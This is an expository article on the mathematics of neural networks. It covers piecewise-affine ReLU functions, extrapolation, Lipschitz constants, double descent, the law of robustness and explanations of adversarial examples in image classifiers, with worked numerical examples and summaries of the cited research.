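# Smoothness, loss surfaces and extrapolation in neural networks

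## What kind of function does a neural network compute?

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters, which a computer sets by fitting the function to examples. An image classifier takes the pixel values of a photograph and returns one score per category. Smoothness concerns how fast the output changes as the input changes, and extrapolation concerns what the function returns for inputs outside the region that the examples cover. Even a network that fits its examples almost perfectly can change its answer after an edit too faint for a person to notice, or give a confident but absurd answer to an input unlike any of the examples. Both failures depend a good deal on the kind of function that the network computes.

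### Layers, parameters and training

The standard feedforward network passes its input through a chain of layers. Each layer multiplies the incoming vector by a matrix of weights W, adds a vector of biases b, and applies a fixed nonlinear function σ, the activation, to every entry of the result. The first part, Wx + b, is an affine map: a linear map plus a constant shift. The last layer normally leaves the activation out. A network with two hidden layers is therefore

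f(x) = W3 σ(W2 σ(W1 x + b1) + b2) + b3,

and each entry of a hidden layer is a unit, or neuron. The activation matters because a chain of affine maps alone would collapse into a single affine map. Most of the theory assumes the rectified linear unit, ReLU(t) = max(0, t), which leaves positive numbers alone and replaces negative ones with zero. Petersen and Zech (2024), in *Mathematical theory of deep learning*, list several smooth activations that mimic it, among them SiLU and GELU.

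A neural network's function class is the set of all functions it can compute with a fixed number of layers and units as its weights and biases vary. Training selects one of these functions by using gradient descent to reduce a loss, a number that measures how badly the outputs match the examples. For numerical targets, the usual loss is the average squared difference between output and target. At each step, gradient descent computes the derivative of the loss with respect to every parameter and subtracts a small multiple of that derivative from the parameter, usually using a small batch of examples instead of all of them. The procedure uses no inputs outside the examples.

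Classification takes one more step. The outputs are then logits, one raw score f_k(x) for each of K classes, and the softmax function turns them into positive numbers that sum to one:

p_k = exp(f_k) / (exp(f_1) + … + exp(f_K)).

The largest of these probabilities is the confidence, and the gap between the highest logit and the next highest is the margin. The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. With two classes and logits of 2 and 0, the confidence is 0.88. Doubling both logits raises it to 0.98 without changing the ranking of the classes. The usual loss for classifiers, the cross-entropy, is minus the logarithm of the probability of the correct class, averaged over the examples. It keeps falling as margins grow, even after the network classifies every example correctly.

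### Input space and parameter space

*On the Geometry of Deep Learning* (Balestriero, Humayun and Baraniuk, 2024) gives the dimensions of AlexNet, the image classifier whose success in 2012 set off the boom in deep learning. AlexNet takes about 150,000 pixel values per image, distinguishes 1,000 classes and has 62 million parameters. Each image is a point in the input space, which has about 150,000 dimensions. A complete setting of the network's parameters is a point in a separate parameter space, which has 62 million dimensions.

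A network with fixed parameters computes a function from inputs to outputs, and this is the function whose smoothness and extrapolation are at issue. The loss surface is the loss on a fixed set of examples as a function of the parameters, and gradient descent moves down it. Both can be called smooth, but a smooth loss surface does not by itself imply a function that varies smoothly with its input. Different parameters can also give the same function. For example, because ReLU(2t) = 2 ReLU(t), doubling the weights and bias going into a unit and halving the weights coming out of it gives exactly the same function at a distant point in parameter space.

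### Affine pieces

With ReLU as the activation the function has a form that one can write down exactly. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, set out the derivation. Take one input x and note which hidden units receive a positive number (the active ones) and which do not. For an active unit, applying ReLU amounts to multiplying by 1; for an inactive one, to multiplying by 0. Put these ones and zeros on the diagonals of two matrices, S1 for the first hidden layer and S2 for the second, and the network above becomes

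f(x) = W3 S2 (W2 S1 (W1 x + b1) + b2) + b3.

No nonlinear step remains, so the layers multiply out to f(x) = Vx + a, where V = W3 S2 W2 S1 W1 and the vector a is the sum of the constant terms.

The same V and a apply to every other input with the same pattern of active units. Each hidden unit contributes one linear inequality, which confines x to one side of a flat boundary, and the inputs that satisfy all the inequalities form a convex polytope called a linear region. Crossing one of its sides switches a unit on or off and changes V, but the output does not jump, so the whole function is continuous and piecewise affine, a many-dimensional version of a graph made of straight segments. Convolutional and residual layers, which most image networks contain, do not change this, as Hein and colleagues point out, and neither does pooling.

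*Neural Network Approximation* (DeVore, Hanin and Petrova, 2020) gives an upper bound of 3^m on the number of regions for a network with m hidden units, or 2^m if one ignores a negligible set of parameter values. With a single hidden layer, the number is often much lower. For example, three units with a two-dimensional input divide the plane along three lines into at most seven regions. The number grows quickly with depth. The paper describes a function with one triangular tooth, which takes two units to compute. Repeatedly composing this function with itself, using two units per layer, gives a sawtooth with 2^(L−1) teeth after L layers, so ten layers with twenty units in total produce 512 teeth.

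But the pieces are far from independent. Twenty units do not have enough parameters to set hundreds of slopes separately, and in a network with one hidden layer, a unit that bends the function at a boundary also contributes everywhere on the active side of that boundary. DeVore and colleagues prove that, as a consequence, a ReLU network with one hidden layer and two or more inputs cannot be nonzero on a bounded patch and zero everywhere else. A network with two hidden layers can, but the result suggests how hard it is to confine a ReLU unit's effect to the region near the data.

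Smooth activations such as GELU round off the creases, so the polytopes are only approximate. Balestriero and colleagues say their analysis does not fully cover transformers, the architecture behind large language models, although transformers contain networks of this kind as building blocks. The polytope picture is still used. *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* (2026) restates it as a finite collection of convex polytopes with an affine map on each.

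### Two functions that agree on the data

Consider two small networks with one input and one output:

f(x) = ReLU(x) − 2 ReLU(x − 1) + ReLU(x − 2)

g(x) = ReLU(x) − 2 ReLU(x − 1)

Both are zero for negative x, climb to 1 at x = 1 and come back down to 0 at x = 2. Up to that point they are the same function. Beyond it the third unit of f switches on and the slopes cancel (1 − 2 + 1 = 0), so f stays at zero for good, whereas g has no such unit and carries on downwards. At x = 10 the values are

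f(10) = 10 − 18 + 8 = 0 and g(10) = 10 − 18 = −8.

The first function is the "hat" that DeVore and colleagues build from three ReLUs. They also give a two-ReLU version, which is g up to a change of scale, and describe it as a hat only on the bounded interval.

Suppose all the training examples lie between 0 and 2. Then f and g have the same loss, whatever the targets are and however many examples there are. An example at x = 3 would distinguish them, since f(3) = 0 and g(3) = −1, but adding a unit that switches on at 3 to either function would produce another function that matches it up to 3 and differs beyond.

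The example also shows how the two spaces are connected. If the third unit's output weight is c, then c = 1 gives f, c = 0 gives g, and the prediction at x = 10 is 8c − 8, which can be any number. On the training interval ReLU(x − 2) is zero, so the derivative of the loss with respect to c is also zero. The loss surface is exactly flat in that direction, and plain gradient descent leaves c at its initial value. In this toy case, that initial value therefore determines the prediction at x = 10. In real training, other factors also influence which of the equally good solutions the network reaches, and therefore how it extrapolates.

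### Universal approximation and its limits

The best-known theorem about neural networks is the universal approximation theorem. Petersen and Zech prove a version for networks with one hidden layer and any number of units. For any continuous function on d-dimensional space, any closed and bounded set K of inputs, and any tolerance ε > 0, some such network stays within ε of the function at every point of K. For any reasonable activation σ, this holds if and only if σ is not a polynomial. Polynomials fail because if σ has degree m, every sum of terms σ(w·x + b) is also a polynomial of degree at most m, however many units the network has.

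The theorem places no restriction on the approximating network outside K, and van Nuland (2023), in *Noncompact uniform universal approximation*, observes that theorems of this type do not exclude errors that grow exponentially with the size of the input. We cannot just drop the restriction to bounded sets, because with ordinary activations no network approximates sin(x) or e^x uniformly over the whole line. For ReLU, this follows from the last two sections. A one-input ReLU network has finitely many kinks, and past the last of them it is a straight line. A sloping line gets arbitrarily far from sin(x), a level line is off by at least 1 somewhere in every period, and e^x grows faster than any line.

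Van Nuland proves that one-layer networks, including those with ReLU activations, can approximate every continuous function that fades to zero at infinity, uniformly over all of space. So, at least for targets of that kind, there are networks whose outputs stay close to zero far from the data.

Universal approximation theorems show only that a suitable network exists. As Petersen and Zech note, they leave open how large the network has to be, and whether gradient descent finds good parameters is a separate question, because the loss is typically not convex and the descent may stop at a local minimum or a saddle point. *The mathematics of adversarial attacks in AI* (2021) presents theorems showing that trained networks can become unstable even though stable and accurate ones exist, and that no algorithm can compute some networks that provably exist. DeVore and colleagues remark that older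 tools such as polynomials, splines and wavelets are also universal, and that universality can hardly be the main reason why networks work so well.

### Near the data and far from it

Sufficiently large networks mostly work well on new inputs from the same source as their training examples, which was a surprise. The forum essay *A Surprising Development in the Study of Multi-layer Parameterized Graphical Function Approximators* recalls the natural expectation that a function with more parameters than examples would reproduce the examples and return nonsense elsewhere. Theorists try to bound the risk, which is the average loss over the source of the examples. The risk can be very low even when the function does badly on inputs that the source hardly ever produces, and there are two quite different places to look for such inputs.

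A network can give wrong answers even on inputs very close to its training examples. The Lipschitz constant measures how sensitive a function is to changes in its input. It is the largest ratio of change in output to change in input over all pairs of inputs, so for the function 3x it is 3. On one linear region of a ReLU network, it is the largest factor by which the matrix V can stretch a vector, and for the whole network it is the largest such factor over all the regions. Measuring it for networks of realistic size is a separate problem. When the constant is large, a small change to the input may be enough to change the network's answer. A small change chosen to do this is called an adversarial perturbation. Balestriero and colleagues give the example of a photograph of a barn that a network classifies as a pig after a nearly undetectable signal is added.

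Other inputs lie far from every training example, or come from a different source, which makes them out-of-distribution. Hein and colleagues cite reports of confident predictions on such inputs, including one from a medical diagnosis task. They also prove that a ReLU classifier's confidence approaches certainty as an input moves away from the origin in almost any direction. They call adversarial examples a "related but different" problem.

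The toy functions show why fixing one problem need not fix the other. Both f and g have Lipschitz constant 1. Near the data this is a strong guarantee, since moving the input by 0.01 moves the output by at most 0.01. But at x = 10, 8 units from the nearest training example, the same constant and the known value of 0 at x = 2 allow any output from −8 to 8, and g(10) = −8. The reverse can also happen. A hat function with corners at 0, 0.001 and 0.002 has slopes of 1,000, so moving the input by 0.001 can change the output from 1 to 0, yet its value at x = 10 is 0, the same as f's.

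## How smoothly do trained networks vary with their input?

For the toy functions f and g, the Lipschitz constant is the steepest slope on the graph. A trained network has too many linear regions to inspect individually, and computing the constant exactly is NP-hard, as Khromov and Singh (2023) note in *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks*. In practice, researchers compute upper and lower bounds on the constant.

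### Bounds from above and below

The product of the layers' spectral norms is an upper bound on a network's Lipschitz constant. The spectral norm ‖W‖ of a matrix W is the largest factor by which W can stretch a vector. Biases cancel when we subtract one output from another, and ReLU never moves two numbers further apart, so two inputs a distance δ apart are at most ‖W1‖δ apart after the first layer, at most ‖W2‖‖W1‖δ apart after the second, and so on. For ten layers of norm 3, the bound is 3^10 = 59,049.

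The true Lipschitz constant equals the product of the layers' norms only if each layer stretches most in the direction that the earlier layers stretched most, and no ReLU removes part of the result. Suppose one layer multiplies the first coordinate by 3 and the second by 1/3, and the next layer does the reverse. Each has norm 3, so the bound for the pair is 9, yet together they return any input with positive coordinates unchanged. Five such pairs make a ten-layer network with a bound of 59,049 and a true constant of 1.

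The lower bound comes from gradients at sampled inputs. For a network with several outputs, the gradient is a matrix called the Jacobian, and on a linear region of a ReLU network it is the matrix V from the affine form Vx + a. The Lipschitz constant is at least the largest Jacobian norm in the sample, because the network has that slope at one of the sampled inputs. The constant may be larger, because the sample can miss a steep region. It would miss the narrow hat with slopes of 1,000 unless an input landed on the hat's 0.002-wide base.

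Khromov and Singh compared both bounds with a near-exact value on a problem small enough to compute one. They trained a ReLU classifier on three overlapping classes of points in a square until it classified every training point correctly. The lower bound, the largest gradient at a training point, was 135.8, and the upper bound, the product of the norms, was 389.1. Sampling a million points across the square gave a near-exact value of 144.2, much closer to the lower bound. The function was steepest along the decision boundary, where the predicted class changes, and that boundary ran close to the training points.

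### Measurements on large networks

For deep networks the two bounds are so far apart that the upper one is useless as an estimate. Khromov and Singh measured ResNet50, a 50-layer image classifier, on 200,000 photographs from the ImageNet collection and found that the bounds differed by about 40 orders of magnitude. The upper bound was already around 10^27 before training. They could give only the lower bound for a vision transformer, because its attention layers multiply parts of the input by one another, so the usual upper bound does not exist.

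Khromov and Singh then tried to raise the lower bound by testing other kinds of input. For the smaller ResNet18, they took the 1,000 ImageNet images with the largest gradients and made a million blends of them. The gradients at these blends were larger than at ordinary training images, but by less than a factor of two. Adversarially perturbed CIFAR-10 images (small photographs in ten classes) raised the estimate only slightly, as did out-of-distribution inputs for a network trained on a simplified digit dataset. These results are good evidence that the lower bound is close to the true Lipschitz constant for inputs near the data, which they call the effective Lipschitz constant. The evidence is weaker for the whole input space, because it has 150,000 dimensions and a million samples leave almost all of it unexplored.

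Training makes the function much steeper. In fully connected networks with hidden layers of 256 and 65,536 units, the lower bound on the Lipschitz constant grew by factors of 63 and 40 respectively during training. Some growth is expected with the cross-entropy loss, because it favours larger margins and doubling every logit also doubles the Lipschitz constant. For the same reason, a raw Lipschitz constant is a poor measure of a classifier's sensitivity unless its margins are also known. But larger logits can't fully explain the growth, because the constant also grew under squared error, where the outputs have fixed targets.

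### The rise and fall with width

Khromov and Singh found that widening a network first made it rougher and then smoother, even though larger networks can represent rougher functions. They trained convolutional networks of increasing width on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. The upper bound, the lower bound and the average gradient norm all grew until the networks were just large enough to fit every training example, a size called the interpolation threshold, and then shrank as the width increased further. The test loss followed the same curve, which is known as double descent, and peaked near the threshold.

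Gamba, Azizpour and Björkman (2023) found the same pattern independently in *On the Lipschitz Constant of Deep Networks and Double Descent*. They trained convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and ResNet18s and vision transformers on CIFAR-10, with up to 20% of the training labels randomly changed. To isolate the effect of width, they left out weight decay, batch normalisation and other explicit regularisers. Their "empirical Lipschitz constant" is the root mean square of the Jacobian norm over the training points, so it could stay low even if the function were very steep at a few points. However, their upper bound also peaked near the threshold, and Khromov and Singh found the same shape in the largest sampled gradient, so the pattern does not depend on this choice of measure.

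The usual explanation is that a network at the threshold has barely enough freedom to fit every label and can do so only by varying sharply, while a much wider network can fit the same labels in many ways and gradient descent tends to find a smoother one. The experiments are consistent with this explanation but don't prove it. Gamba and colleagues also derive a link between input gradients and the curvature of the loss surface, which is relevant to the claim that flat minima give smooth functions.

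A network can have a small Lipschitz constant because it has failed to fit its data. If the labels are random and the network is too small to memorise them, the best it can do is predict the average everywhere, and that function has a Lipschitz constant of 0. Khromov and Singh tested this on CIFAR-10 by shuffling between none and all of the labels. At a given width, the lower bound on the Lipschitz constant first rose with the share of shuffled labels, as the network fitted them, and then fell once there were too many to fit. The widest networks fitted even random labels more smoothly than narrower ones did.

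### Low frequencies first, and few linear regions

We can also describe smoothness in terms of frequency. A function on an interval can be written as a sum of waves, and a wave with amplitude A and k cycles per unit of length has a maximum slope of 2πAk. With an amplitude of 0.1, one cycle per unit gives a maximum slope of 0.63, and 100 cycles give 63. A function with a small Lipschitz constant can therefore contain fast waves only if their amplitudes are small.

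Gradient descent tends to fit the low-frequency parts of a target function before the high-frequency parts, which Rahaman and co-authors named spectral bias. A network with one input and one hidden layer shows how this can happen. Under squared error, the derivative of the loss with respect to the output weight of a unit ReLU(x − b) is proportional to the sum of (error × ReLU(x − b)) over the examples. If the network's output is too low across a wide stretch of inputs, the errors there all have the same sign and add up, so the weight changes quickly. If the target oscillates rapidly around the output, positive and negative errors nearly cancel, so the weight hardly changes.

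Networks sometimes never learn the fast-varying part of a function. Gamst and Walker (2017), in *The energy landscape of a simple neural network*, built a ReLU network by hand with five hidden layers of five units, whose output was a slow curve plus a fast sawtooth. They then trained new networks of the same size on that output, so a perfect fit was possible. The training data were 320 points that covered all 32 of the output's straight segments. In 320,000 training runs, half with gradient descent and half with the optimiser Adadelta, the networks typically learned the slow curve without the sawtooth. A few Adadelta runs learned part of the sawtooth, but even the best did not reach the perfect fit.

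The same experiment shows that a trained network may use few of its possible linear regions. Gamst and Walker also constructed a network of this size, with 25 hidden units, whose graph has 3,125 peaks and valleys, yet training failed to reproduce a target with about a hundredth as many pieces. They report from their earlier work that randomly initialised networks are far simpler than the theoretical maximum, and that complexity grows gradually during training but stays far below that maximum. The exponential region counts in the theory are therefore achievable with carefully chosen weights, which training rarely finds.

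These networks are tiny and have a single input, and Gamst and Walker say that a larger network can learn their sawtooth. Spectral bias makes rapid variation slow or difficult to learn, but not impossible, since the wide networks did memorise random labels.

### The law of robustness

Noisy labels limit how smooth a network can be. If two nearby inputs have different labels and the network fits both, it must be steep between them. In high dimensions, random inputs are usually far apart, so this argument alone barely limits smoothness. *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry* (Bubeck and Sellke, 2021) showed that the number of parameters then limits how smooth the network can be.

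Let the training set have n points in d dimensions, and let the network have p parameters. The law of robustness states that, with high probability, every network of the given kind that fits the training labels more closely than their noise level must satisfy

Lip(f) ≥ c √(nd / p),

where c hides logarithmic factors and depends on how far below the noise level the training error lies. The theorem has three main assumptions:

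- The labels contain noise: even someone who knew the true source of the data could not predict them perfectly from the inputs. Without noise, a smooth function in the class might fit every label, and no lower bound could hold.
- The inputs satisfy isoperimetry, or come from a mixture of sources that do. This means that any function with Lipschitz constant L is nearly constant on most inputs: the probability that it differs from its mean by t or more is at most 2 exp(−dt² / 2kL²), for some constant k. Gaussian inputs and points spread evenly over a sphere, suitably scaled, have this property. With d = 3,072, L = 1, k = 1 and t = 0.1, the probability is below one in a million.
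- The weights are bounded, by at most a polynomial in n and d, and a small change in the weights makes a correspondingly small change in the function.

To sketch the proof, suppose the labels are coin flips between −1 and 1. A fixed function with Lipschitz constant L must be far from its mean on a large share of the points to fit them. By isoperimetry, this has probability roughly exp(−d/L²) at each such point, and so roughly exp(−nd/L²) for all of them. Among N candidate functions, the chance that at least one fits is at most N exp(−nd/L²), which is tiny unless log N is about nd/L² or more. A network can compute infinitely many functions, but if its weights are bounded, a fine grid over the parameters contains a close match for each of them. The logarithm of the number of grid points is p, up to logarithmic factors. So p must be at least about nd/L², which rearranges to the law.

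CIFAR-10's training set has n = 50,000 images of dimension d = 3,072, so nd is about 154 million. Ignoring constants, the lower bound is √154 ≈ 12 for a network with 1 million parameters and about 1 for one with 150 million. A network needs only about n parameters to fit the points at all, so by this estimate fitting them smoothly takes about d times as many.

However, the law gives only a lower bound on the Lipschitz constant. For a network with a billion parameters the bound is about 0.4, but the theorem allows the actual constant to be 1,000. A larger network can still compute any steep function that a smaller one can, because the output weights of its extra units can be zero. Bubeck and Sellke show that smooth solutions exist at the larger size by placing a smooth bump on each training point, scaled to its label. This construction takes n(d + 1) parameters and keeps the Lipschitz constant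 bounded. The double-descent experiments are better evidence on whether gradient descent finds similar solutions. The law also does not apply to a network that stops training before it fits the noise.

### Weaker assumptions and a first test

Real images do not come from a Gaussian, and it is unclear what value to use for d. Bubeck and Sellke suggest an effective dimension well below the number of pixels. In a comparison they call highly speculative, the law then requires 10^6 to 10^7 parameters for the handwritten digits of MNIST. In earlier experiments by other researchers, robustly trained networks reached about 90% accuracy under attack with 2 × 10^5 parameters and about 95% with 3 × 10^6. For ImageNet, they estimated 10^10 to 10^11 parameters, well above the number in the robust networks of the time.

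Wu, Huang and Zhang (2023), in *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry*, dropped the earlier assumption about the inputs and required only that they lie in a bounded region. The lower bound becomes √(n/p), without the factor d. For 50,000 points and a million parameters it is about 0.2, which is too low to be much of a constraint. They conclude that p of order n may be enough for smooth fitting on general data, but stress that this condition is necessary, not sufficient.

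Their second bound applies to every function, with any number of parameters. Fitting noisy labels requires a Lipschitz constant of order at least n^(1/d), because n points in a bounded d-dimensional region must crowd together as n grows. For n = 50,000, n^(1/d) is about 3 when d = 10 and practically 1 when d = 3,072. In the second case, it would grow much only if the number of examples were more than exponential in d. The bound implies that more data makes smooth fitting harder.

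Two results from 2026 extend the law. Three-layer networks need the bound on the weights, since Bubeck and Sellke constructed a counterexample without it. Shmalo (2026), in *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights*, proves that two-layer ReLU networks do not need it, though the result is weaker by one logarithmic factor. At a typical point on a crease, no other unit can cancel the change of slope, and a function with Lipschitz constant L cannot change slope by more than 2L, so the strength of each crease is limited however large the original weights are. *The Price of Robustness* (2026) gives a version for classifiers, using a bound in which the Lipschitz constant is divided by the average confidence of the predictions.

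None of these theorems directly covers robust generalisation, which means low error on new inputs even after the worst perturbation of a permitted size. Bubeck and Sellke left the connection as an open problem. In *Does Order Matter*, Mandal, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) address it by replacing a function f with two others, which give f's highest and lowest values within distance ρ of each input. Both have Lipschitz constants no larger than f's, and the worst squared error within that distance always equals the squared error of one of the two. The robust problem is therefore at most a constant factor more complex than the ordinary one, and the lower bound is still of order n^(1/d). When they consider only functions whose robust loss is already small, the required constant does depend on ρ.

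Mandal and colleagues also measured how a lower estimate of the Lipschitz constant changes with n and p on MNIST, and report that it follows the order predicted by Wu and colleagues more closely than √(nd/p). The two predictions are easy to tell apart because ten times as much data multiplies √(nd/p) by 3.2, but the n^(1/10) in Wu and colleagues' prediction by only 1.26. Both formulas are lower bounds, so a measured constant above both is consistent with both. Results from one dataset of digits don't establish which bound is closer to the actual constant for photographs or text.

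### Average slope and steepest slope

The law concerns a function's steepest slope, which can be very different from its average slope. Bubeck and Sellke point out that a function can fit all n noisy labels while its average squared gradient over the input distribution is exponentially small. The construction with bumps suggests how this is possible. In 3,072 dimensions, halving the radius of a ball shrinks its volume by a factor of 2^3072, so narrow bumps around the training points take up almost none of the space, and the function can be flat nearly everywhere else.

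Even at a point where the network is steep, most directions are nearly flat. For one output with gradient v, a small step changes the output by the length of the step times the component of v in that direction. In d dimensions, the component of v along a random direction is typically about 1/√d of the length of v, or about 1/55 for d = 3,072. If v has length 12, a step of 0.1 along it changes the output by 1.2, provided the input stays in the same linear region, while a random step of the same length typically changes it by about 0.02. A network can therefore look stable when tested with random noise and still be steep in the few directions that adversarial perturbations follow.

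## Why can a tiny change to the input flip the answer?

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues looked for the few directions in which a trained network is steep. Given an image x and a wrong class, they searched for the shortest change r that made the network assign x + r to that class, while keeping every pixel value between 0 and 1. Finding the shortest r exactly is hard, so they used a gradient-based optimiser to minimise a weighted sum of the length of r and the loss for the wrong class. This resembles training, except that the parameters stay fixed and the input changes.

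The search succeeded for every image and every network tested. For AlexNet, the average distortion over 64 images was 0.0065 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1, less than two of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file. On handwritten digits, Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the images hardly readable, yet about half were still classified correctly. Adversarial perturbations with a standard deviation of only about 0.06 caused every image to be misclassified.

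The perturbations also transferred to other networks. Szegedy and colleagues split the MNIST training set into two halves of 30,000 digits and trained a network on each. Perturbations computed for one network made the other misclassify 5.9% of the test digits, against 2.4% for random noise of about the same size. When they enlarged the perturbations to a standard deviation of 0.1, the error rose to 43%, against 2.7% for noise of that size. The two networks shared no training examples, so they must have learned similar weak directions from the data, although fooling the second network took a larger step. *Universal adversarial perturbations* (2016) showed that some directions are also shared across images. A single, nearly imperceptible perturbation changed the label of most natural images, and it also worked on other networks.

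Szegedy and colleagues tentatively compared adversarial examples to the rational numbers. A number drawn at random from the real line is almost never rational, yet there is a rational number arbitrarily close to every real number. On this view, a very nonlinear function has tiny pockets of error all over the input space. But it is hard to see why two separately trained networks would have them in the same places.

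### Many small changes that add up

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, argued that the networks are too linear, not too nonlinear. Take a single output w·x with d inputs, and let each input change by at most ε. A perturbation η changes the output by w·η, and each term w_i η_i is at most ε|w_i|. Setting η_i = ε sign(w_i) reaches this maximum for every input at once, so the worst-case change is

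ε(|w_1| + … + |w_d|) = εmd,

where m is the average size of a weight.

A CIFAR-10 image has d = 3,072 inputs. With weights of size m = 0.01 and input changes of size ε = 8/255, the output can move by 3,072 × 0.01 × 8/255 ≈ 0.96 if all the changes push it the same way. If the signs of the changes are random, most of the terms cancel, and the typical change is εm√d, or about 0.017. The worst case is √d ≈ 55 times larger, although each input changes by the same small amount in both cases.

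For a network, Goodfellow and colleagues replaced w with the gradient of the loss with respect to the input and took a single step of ε times its sign, which they call the fast gradient sign method. On MNIST with ε = 0.25, a linear softmax classifier misclassified 99.9% of the perturbed images. A maxout network, which is piecewise affine like a ReLU network, misclassified 89.4%, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers. On CIFAR-10 with ε = 0.1, a convolutional maxout network misclassified 87%. The frequent success of such a crude step is evidence that the networks are close to linear over the distances involved.

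Goodfellow and colleagues also tracked the logits for one digit as they moved it along the perturbation direction. The logits changed in long, nearly straight segments, and the wrong class persisted over a wide range of step sizes. We would not expect this if adversarial examples lay in tiny pockets of the input space. Linearity could also explain why adversarial examples transfer between networks, if networks trained on the same task resemble the same linear classifier. To test this, they gave the maxout network's adversarial examples to a softmax classifier and to a network of radial basis functions, whose outputs fade with distance from a centre. Among the examples that both it and the maxout network got wrong, the softmax classifier chose the same wrong class as the maxout network 84.6% of the time. The corresponding figure for the radial network was 54.3%. They conceded that linearity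 does not explain every shared mistake.

Taken literally, the linear explanation assumes that the network is linear all the way from an image to its adversarial version. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) located the boundaries between linear regions exactly along lines through the input space, and found that the two images lie in different regions. It also found that the network was less linear in the direction of the fast gradient sign step than in random directions. The paper concludes that this falsifies the explanation's basic assumption. The result does rule out a single affine map over the whole step, but the sum εmd only needs the gradient to point in roughly the same direction throughout, which it can do even if it changes at every boundary.

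### Tilted boundaries

A more serious objection is that linearity alone does not make a classifier fragile. Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, point out that w·x can grow with d just as fast as the worst-case change does. They enlarged MNIST's 3s and 7s from 28 × 28 to 200 × 200 pixels and trained a support vector machine, a standard linear classifier, at each size. They needed perturbations of length 4.6 for the small images and 31 for the large ones to make the classifier get 99% of the test digits wrong. Both lengths work out to about 0.16 per pixel, so the classifier was no more fragile with fifty times as many inputs.

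Tanay and Griffin also constructed two classes that a linear classifier separates without any adversarial examples. In every image the left half is random noise, and the right half is black in one class and white in the other. The classifier learned to ignore the left half and weight the right half evenly. Changing its answer requires moving every pixel on the right by more than 0.5, past mid-grey, and a person would agree that the image had changed. This threshold doesn't depend on the number of pixels, because the worst-case change and the gap between the classes are both sums over the same pixels.

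Tanay and Griffin attribute this sensitivity to how the boundary between the classes lies relative to the data. Suppose that the data vary along one axis, with one class at −1 and the other at +1, and do not vary at all along a second axis. A boundary at right angles to the first axis is at distance 1 from both classes. If we rotate it about the origin by 89 degrees, it still classifies every example correctly, but its distance from each class falls to cos 89°, or about 0.017. A small step along the second axis can then change the answer. The same can happen when the data vary slightly along the second axis. In one of Tanay and Griffin's calculations, the variances along the two axes are 1 and 10^−6, and tilting the boundary from 9 to 81 degrees changes the classification of only 0.2% of the data.

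Tanay and Griffin found that stronger regularisation (a heavier penalty on large weights) reduced the tilt in support vector machines, and concluded that the strongest adversarial examples are a symptom of overfitting. Their mathematics covers only linear classifiers. For deep networks, *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) conjectures that training on adversarial examples removes tilt along directions of low variance. This would also explain why adversarial perturbations for networks trained this way look more like real image content.

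The two arguments about linearity differ mainly in how fast w·x grows with the dimension d. In the enlarged digits, the weights line up with the image content, so w·x grows like d. If the signs of the weights are unrelated to the image, the terms of w·x mostly cancel, and it grows only like √d. For pixel values of about 0.5 and the weights used above, w·x is then typically 0.01 × 0.5 × 55 ≈ 0.28, so a perturbation that can move it by 0.96 easily flips its sign. The signs of an untrained network's weights are unrelated to the image.

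### Networks with random weights

Daniely and Mehalel (2026) prove in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* that small perturbations flip the answer of most convolutional networks with random weights. The sign of the network's single output decides between two classes. For any fixed input with entries between −1 and 1, a single gradient step of bounded length reverses that sign with probability at least 0.95. An input with d entries, most of them well away from zero, has a length of order √d, so the step is of order 1/√d relative to the input. For d = 3,072 that is about 2%, ignoring constants. Up to such constants, the perturbation can't be shorter in general, because flipping the sign of a random linear function already requires one of order ‖x‖/√d. Earlier proofs for perturbations this small covered only fully connected networks.

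The proof rests on three lemmas, each of which holds with high probability for some constants a and C:

- The output is small: |H(x)| is at most a.
- The gradient is large: its length at x is at least C.
- The gradient is stable: anywhere within distance 2a/C of x, it differs from the gradient at x by at most C/3.

The gradient therefore has length at least C − C/3 = 2C/3 throughout that ball. If H(x) is positive, following the gradient downhill for a distance of 2a/C lowers the output by at least (2a/C) × (2C/3) = 4a/3. This is more than a, so the output becomes negative. Daniely and Mehalel need a somewhat longer argument to replace the continuous path with a single step.

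The third lemma shows that the gradient stays roughly constant over the length of the perturbation, as the linear explanation requires. This holds because the gradient in a large random network is spread over many units that each contribute little, so switching some of them on or off hardly changes the total.

The theorem assumes a constant number of layers, a large enough image, and widths that do not increase too much from layer to layer. It also requires smooth activations, which excludes ReLU but not its smooth variants. Daniely and Mehalel conjecture that a similar proof would work for ReLU. The main limitation is that the theorem covers only networks with random weights. An untrained network has not learned any right answers that a small change could flip. Networks grow much steeper during training, as the measurements of Lipschitz constants showed, but their margins grow too, and the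 theorem does not determine which effect is larger.

### Is fragility inevitable in high dimensions?

Some theories attribute adversarial examples to the input distribution alone, whatever the classifier. Like the law of robustness, they rely on isoperimetry, under which a function with a small Lipschitz constant is nearly constant on most inputs. One such function is the distance from an input to the nearest misclassified input. It has Lipschitz constant 1, because moving the input by t changes the distance by at most t. The distance is zero for misclassified inputs, so unless these are extremely rare, it must be small for almost all inputs.

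If a classifier errs on 1% of Gaussian inputs with a standard deviation of 1 in each coordinate, at least half of all inputs lie within distance 2.33 of an error, and 99% lie within 4.65, in any number of dimensions. In 3,072 dimensions, a typical input has length 55, so 4.65 is about 8% of its length. Lowering the error rate hardly helps, because even at one error in a million, half of all inputs are within 4.75 of an error. If photographs behaved like this, every imperfect classifier, including a person, would be fragile.

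But the pixels of a photograph are strongly correlated, which weakens the result. Suppose the overall brightness of CIFAR-sized photographs has a standard deviation of 0.15. Along the direction in which all 3,072 pixels brighten together, the standard deviation is then 0.15 × √3,072 ≈ 8.3. If a classifier errs only on the brightest 1% of images, its errors are about 19 units away from an image of average brightness, whereas changing every pixel by 8/255 moves an image only 1.7 units. So a 1% error rate does not by itself put errors close to most images. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) object more generally, in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, that theories of this kind often fail to fully capture what happens in practice. High dimension lets small changes add up, but the case that it makes fragility inevitable is weak for natural images.

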